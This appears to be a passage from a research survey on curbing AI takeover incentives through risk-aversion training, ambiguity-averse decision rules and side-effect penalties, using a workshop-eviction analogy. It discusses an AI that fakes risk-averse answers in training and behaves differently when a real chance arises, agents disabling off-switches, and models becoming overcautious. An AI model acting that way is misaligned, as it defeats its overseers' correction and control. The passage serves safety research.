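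Some models seem to become more risk-averse as the stakes rise. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measures the *risk premium*, the percentage by which a model values a gamble below its expected value. As the expected value rises from $10 to $10 million, the premium grows from about 5 per cent to about 15 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, and from around zero to about 8 per cent for GPT 5.6 Sol. Two open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stay close to risk-neutral at all stakes. One suggested explanation is that the frontier models copy a pattern in human choices from their training data.

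These models become more cautious as the stakes rise, but much less so than Thornley and MacAskill's AI. For a coin flip between nothing and 20 dollars, an AI with an α of 0.01 has a premium of 5 per cent, the same as Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. If the prize were 20 million dollars, that AI would value the flip at only about 69 dollars, while a model with a 15 per cent premium would value it at 8.5 million. A 15 per cent premium at those stakes corresponds to an α of about 0.00000003, which would raise the payment in the 51-to-50 example from 393 dollars to around 130 million. Nobody knows how risk-averse the models would be in a gamble on the whole world.

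Developers would therefore have to make the AI more risk-averse, and they can train it only on small gambles. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether such training carries over to enormous gambles. They trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, with α = 0.01 as the target. They then asked it to choose between a safe option, representing cooperation, and a risky one with an astronomically large prize, representing rebellion.

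| Training method | Share of astronomical-stakes questions on which Qwen3-8B chose the safe option |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Worked risk-averse answers | About 70% |
| Worked answers, including some questions where the best options tie | About 70% |
| Pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation) | 52% |
| Adding a fixed signal to the model's internal activity (activation steering) | 39% |

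The training carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude, and Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen and in models from the Gemma and Llama families. They also trained a model to score answers, which ranked risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives 99.6 per cent of the time, but recognising a good answer is easier than giving one. They conclude that risk aversion does not yet carry over reliably enough to serve as a failsafe. Even the best versions took the risky option in many cases, and a real AI might need only one chance to take over.

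A model may also learn the form of the training questions instead of the attitude they are meant to teach. To avoid this, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, described a risk-averse character in plain language and trained four models, two sizes each of Qwen and Gemma, to behave as if that description were always in their prompt. The training used open-ended situations, such as allocating research computing or responding to an incident, and left out menus of options with numerical odds.

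One test question gives the model a bank balance of $70,000 and two choices. The first has an 86 per cent chance of winning $28,000 and a 14 per cent chance of losing the whole balance. The second has a 78 per cent chance of winning $890,000 and a 22 per cent chance of losing the whole balance. A risk-neutral agent takes the second, but the target agent takes the first because, with α = 0.01, its choice at these sums depends almost entirely on the chance of losing everything.

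Dhoot and colleagues then changed the questions, requiring the model to choose through a software tool in some and replacing the numbers with words such as "likely" in others. On the Qwen models, the best character-trained versions made the target choice in 90 and 95 per cent of cases on average, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for the methods that Zhang and colleagues used. On the Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better. When the researchers removed the menu of options and asked the models to divide a budget freely, those trained by the older methods often put all of it into the gamble.

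The training also had side effects. The larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question designed to test whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. Too much caution is the fault that leads an AI to steal 10 dollars. All four models also came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly. The researchers did not intend this, but it might make an AI care less about the distant future and so less about a takeover.

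The questions with words in place of numbers come closest to ambiguity, but "likely" still gives the model a rough idea of the odds. Thornley and MacAskill recognise that an AI might be risk-averse at a roulette table but not when considering rebellion, where the probabilities are unclear. They suggest paying the AI during its ordinary training, with each unit of reward earning whatever sum raises the target utility by a fixed step. If the step is 0.1, the first unit earns $10.54, the second $11.78 and the ninth $69.31, because a richer AI needs more money to gain the same utility. Maximising average reward then also maximises average utility, and the trainers don't need to know what odds the AI has in mind.

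This method would teach the AI to act on the true odds in its training environments. It would not teach the AI what to do when it can't learn the odds, so an AI trained this way might be risk-averse and still have any attitude to ambiguity. To predict whether it would accept a deal, a developer would have to measure and compare its doubts about being paid and its doubts about taking over. The published results on these models come from choices between options that the researchers wrote, mostly with stated odds and imaginary money, and a model may guess that such a question is a test. Thornley and MacAskill worry that an AI that already wanted to take over would give the risk-averse answer during training and behave differently once it had a real opportunity. Nobody can safely test this by giving it such an opportunity.

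## Decision rules that weaken the incentive

Designers can also change an agent's decision rule without changing its goals or uncertainty. One way is to give the agent a prior over hypotheses, as infra-Bayesianism does. Several other rules need no prior, and the workshop example can be used to compare them. The workshop's owner can carry on and risk eviction, or sue for a permanent right to stay, with an 80 per cent chance of winning and immediate ruin if the suit fails. Suppose the hazard, which is the chance of eviction each period, lies between zero and some ceiling. A maximin owner sues if that ceiling is above 2.3 per cent.

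### Minimising the greatest regret

An option's *regret* under a given model is its shortfall from the best option under that model. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 that a planner with no probabilities should choose the option whose greatest regret is smallest:

$$\min_{a}\ \max_{P\in C}\Big[\max_{b}\,\mathbb{E}_P\,u(b)-\mathbb{E}_P\,u(a)\Big]$$

This rule is called *minimax regret*. For the workshop, the regrets are as follows.

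| Hazard | Value of carrying on | Value of suing | Regret from carrying on | Regret from suing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 14 | 0 | 6 |
| 5% | 10.3 | 14 | 3.7 | 0 |
| 10% | 6.9 | 14 | 7.1 | 0 |

Measured by regret, suing also has a bad case, in which the owner risked ruin to escape a landlord who would never have evicted anyone. If the ceiling is 5 per cent, the greatest regret is 3.7 for carrying on and 6 for suing, so the owner carries on. If it is 10 per cent, carrying on has the greater regret, at 7.1, so the owner sues. The choice changes at 7.9 per cent.

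With only two options, minimax regret chooses as if the models most favourable to each were equally likely. The owner's best guess of 1 per cent does not affect the choice, and evidence that a high hazard is improbable can affect it only by removing that hazard from the set.

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain why planners often prefer minimising regret to planning for the worst case. Regret gives weight only to scenarios in which the choice makes a difference, so a disaster in which every option does about equally badly no longer determines the decision. The society that celebrated because extinction might be certain now works on safety, because its regret would be at most 6 for doing so, but 44 for celebrating if extinction was avoidable. The agent that burned its energy also stops if burning loses a lot in the ordinary world,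 since burning has a regret of 0.7 there and acting normally has a regret of 0.3 in the hostile world. But if burning loses only 0.01 in the ordinary world, the agent still burns.

Anderson and Zachary also simulated random problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options, with costs between 0 and 1. Minimax regret gave an average cost of 0.329, compared with 0.343 for minimising the worst cost.

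The rule's best-known fault is that options nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose the ceiling is 10 per cent and the owner could also borrow heavily to expand. Expansion would be worth 22 with no hazard, and its value would fall steadily to nothing at 10 per cent. The owner rejects it, because its greatest regret is 14. But having the option raises the greatest regret of suing from 6 to 8 and leaves that of carrying on at 7.1, so the owner now carries on instead of suing. An option that did very well at high hazards could push the owner the other way. Anderson and Zachary warn that when a planner chooses between firms' projects, this lets firms manipulate the process. *Choice Structures in Games* gives a related example in which removing one option breaks a tie between two others. According to the 2023 paper, this never happens under maximin expected utility.

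Minimax regret can also lead the owner to postpone suing forever. With a ceiling of 5 per cent, the owner could plan to wait 14 periods and then sue, which has a greatest regret of about 2.9, less than either suing now or never suing. But if the ambiguity set is the same 14 periods later, the owner would then plan to wait another 14. Even with a ceiling of 10 per cent, waiting six periods has a greatest regret of 4.4, so an owner who keeps replanning never sues. Such an owner sues at once only if the hazard might be above 47 per cent. An owner who foresaw the endless postponement would compare suing now with never suing, as in the table. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) gives axioms for a version of minimax regret whose plans stay consistent as data arrive.

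Someone has to list the options and scenarios. Anderson and Zachary show that when a planner chooses *n* continuous quantities, at most *n* + 1 scenarios determine the answer. A planner who avoids arbitrary probabilities may therefore rely on an arbitrary choice of a few scenarios instead. Planning over many steps also makes regret harder to compute. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) gives a method that is exact when the uncertainties are independent but trades accuracy against computing time when they are linked.

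To minimise regret, a learning agent also needs an estimate of the best result it could have achieved. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the top-left corner of a maze. With standard training, the mouse learned to go to the corner wherever the cheese was, unless about 10 per cent of the training mazes put the cheese elsewhere. Training that concentrated on mazes with high regret taught it to find the cheese even when only 1 per cent of the training mazes did so. But in a harder game with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than standard training when it had to estimate the best possible score from experience. It did much better when the researchers calculated that score exactly. The researchers also found that training on the worst expected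 value can teach the wrong goal if some situations offer little reward to any policy, which resembles the problem of hopeless models.

### Improving on a baseline under every model

Regret compares each option with the best one available. A designer can instead compare it with a fixed baseline, such as the policy now in use. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, look for the policy π with the largest guaranteed improvement over a baseline policy π<sub>B</sub>:

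$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in C}\big[V_P(\pi)-V_P(\pi_B)\big]$$

The baseline scores zero, so the chosen policy does at least as well as the baseline under every model in the set. Like Bewley's inertia, this rule favours the status quo, but it also picks among the policies that improve on the baseline.

If carrying on is the baseline, suing scores −6 in the worst case, because the hazard may be zero. The owner therefore stays, however high the hazard might be. This is a mistake when the danger is real. At a true hazard of 10 per cent, staying is worth 6.9 and suing 14, and at 50 per cent, staying is worth only 1.9. The owner sues only after ruling out every hazard below 2.3 per cent.

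The rule still allows modest improvements. Suppose longer opening hours would raise the workshop's income by 5 per cent at no cost, and the ceiling is 5 per cent. The gain is at least 0.5 under every model, so the owner extends the hours. Petrik and colleagues contrast this with a common test that compares the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case. The longer hours would fail that test because 10.8 is less than 20. Even the current policy would fail when compared with itself, since its worst case is 10.3 and its best is 20.

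The best policy may have to randomise. In an example by Petrik and colleagues, there are two possible changes to the baseline, and each improves on it by 1 under a different one of two models and by nothing under the other. Neither change guarantees an improvement, but choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees an expected improvement of one half.

Finding the best policy is NP-hard, so Petrik and colleagues propose an approximation that treats the baseline's estimated transition probabilities as exact. They argue that this is reasonable because the data usually come from running the baseline, and they prove that it reduces the problem to ordinary maximin, which is much easier to solve. For the owner, this fixes the hazard of carrying on at the estimated 1 per cent. Carrying on is then worth 16.8, and the owner doesn't sue. The approximation removes the doubt about the default that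 made a takeover attractive, but it is least reliable for rare dangers, which may not have appeared in the record yet.

The designer must supply the baseline and a bound on the model's errors, which can come from data. The rule guarantees only that the new policy will do no worse than the baseline, so if the baseline is a current policy that is slowly poisoning a river, the new policy may do the same.

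### Pessimism about selected questions

Cohen's proposal to limit pessimism to certain questions requires no baseline. In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, he suggests an agent that is pessimistic about the question "Am I telling a lie right now?" and otherwise risk-neutral. Such an agent would not be pessimistic about unrelated questions, such as whether God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays.

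The designers give the agent data in which lying always earned the lowest possible reward. The most likely explanation may be that people punish only the lies they notice, but the data also fit a model in which every lie is punished. The adversary can choose that model, so lying earns the lowest possible reward in the agent's worst case. Because the agent trains inside the adversary's model, it can try subtle new lies there and find that they fail too.

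The effect on the workshop depends on which questions are on the list. An owner who is pessimistic only about whether a plan involves lying uses the best guess for everything else, so carrying on is worth 16.8 and the owner stays. An owner who is pessimistic only about eviction sues, as before. If the best guess of the hazard were 5 per cent, even an owner with no pessimism would sue, because suing would be worth 14 and carrying on only 10.3. Only pessimism about the lawsuit could then stop the owner from suing. To restrain an agent, designers should therefore make it pessimistic about the drastic action and neutral about the default.

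That requires someone to think of the question in advance and collect labelled examples, such as Cohen's truths and lies. Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem required neither, because their agent was pessimistic about every event it had never caused. An agent with a list is not especially cautious about harms missing from the list.

### Mixing the worst case with the best

One of the milder rules in the treatment example, which weighs the worst case against the best, goes back to a proposal by the economist Leonid Hurwicz in 1951. In the version for sets of probabilities, each option has the value

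$$\alpha\min_{P\in C}\mathbb{E}_P\,u(a)+(1-\alpha)\max_{P\in C}\mathbb{E}_P\,u(a)$$

where α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 this is maximin, and at α = 0 it looks only at the best case, as *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2020) notes. That paper also allows the worst and best cases to come from different sets.

With a ceiling of 5 per cent, the owner sues only if α is above about 0.62, and with a ceiling of 10 per cent, only if it is above 0.46. An owner with an α below about 0.31 never sues, even if the chance of eviction next period could be as high as 100 per cent.

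The mixture can also make a takeover more attractive. Suppose the owner knows that the hazard is 5 per cent, but knows only that the chance of winning the lawsuit is between 30 and 100 per cent. Suing is worth 4 in the worst case and 18 in the best, while carrying on is worth 10.3. A maximin owner therefore carries on, but an owner who weighs the two cases equally values the lawsuit at 11 and sues. Giving weight to the best case restrains the agent only when most of its uncertainty is about the default.

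A very large prize makes this worse. If the best case for suing were worth 1,000, the owner would sue at any α below about 0.99. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) gives a similar example, in which the mixture keeps choosing the same option until α passes 0.9999. This is a reason to be wary of the rule for an AI system that might see a small chance of enormous gains from taking control.

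It is also unclear how to choose α. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) reports a suggestion to treat it as the planner's own probability that the ambiguity will turn out badly, but describes the rule as weakly justified in other respects. A designer who could state that probability for each option could use it directly, with little need for a mixture.

### Penalising side effects

All of these rules judge a takeover by its results for the agent. A side-effect penalty lowers the agent's score for changing its surroundings, whether or not the change helps it. The simplest version is a fixed penalty for suing. To stop a maximin owner from suing, the penalty would have to exceed 3.7 at a ceiling of 5 per cent, 7.1 at 10 per cent and 13 if the owner can't rule out certain eviction next period. A designer who doesn't know the worst case the agent plans for can't be sure a given penalty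 is enough.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, designed a penalty called *attainable utility preservation*. The designer gives the agent its main reward *R* and a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random. For each auxiliary reward *i*, *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, *a*) is the most the agent could expect to earn after taking action *a* in state *s*. The agent then maximises

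$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where ∅ means doing nothing for one step and λ sets the size of the penalty. An action is costly if it greatly changes how well the agent could pursue other goals. Gains count as much as losses because an agent that disables its off-switch gains the ability to do many things. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage it.

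Turner and colleagues tested several versions in five small grid worlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person or disabling its off-switch. It also had to avoid returning a rescued vase to a conveyor belt that would destroy it or interfering with a moving pallet unrelated to its task.

| What the penalty compares each action with | Changes it counts | Tests failed |
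|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing now, with later effects traced forward | Gains and losses | None |
| Doing nothing now, without tracing later effects | Gains and losses | Off-switch |
| Doing nothing now, with later effects traced forward | Losses only | Off-switch |
| The state at the start | Gains and losses | Off-switch and pallet |
| What would have happened if the agent had never acted | Gains and losses | Vase |

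The vase test shows how a penalty can create a new incentive. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an agent penalized for differences from that outcome is penalized for as long as the vase survives. Once it has been rewarded for saving the vase, it lets the vase break.

The version that doesn't trace later effects fails because an agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch at the next step, so disabling it now looks like a small change. The workshop case has the same problem. Suppose the hazard is 5 per cent and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each period the workshop stays open. After discounting, suing now gives 16 expected periods and waiting one period before suing gives 15.4, so the penalty for suing now is only about 4 per cent of the scale. The penalty would be 56 per cent if the baseline were never suing, which gives 10.3.

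The penalty also depends on averages, so it can be zero even though suing carries a one-in-five chance of immediate ruin. This happens if the hazard is about 1.3 per cent, because suing and never suing then both give 16 expected periods.

Five random auxiliary rewards were enough in the crate test, which suggests that designers need not guess the right goals. They must still choose λ and the action that counts as doing nothing. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes its task, because reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can't earn any auxiliary reward. Doing nothing may also be harmful, as with the reactor. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust λ automatically from observed failures. Their method still needs a harmless baseline action, and they consider it poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

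In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) reports that the original method also works in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, with little loss of performance on the task. He acknowledges that he has no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

Most recent work on language-model agents penalises specific harms. *RLVP* (2026) describes training that penalised breaking hand-written rules, such as checking a precondition before acting and not repeating a request someone has just refused. Violations fell almost to zero in simple administration and customer-service tasks, and success rates stayed high. On a harder benchmark, harmful actions fell to about a sixth, but the small model rarely solved the tasks with or without the penalty.

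In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could do favours for one another that sometimes damaged the work of an absent team. A penalty for such damage cut the share of risky favours that caused harm from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. It also cut the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent, so some of the improvement came from helping less. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly tested finished language-model agents for side effects rather than training agents to avoid them.

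The penalties in these experiments cover harms the researchers had already identified. An agent could take control of something for fear of what might otherwise happen without incurring any of these penalties.
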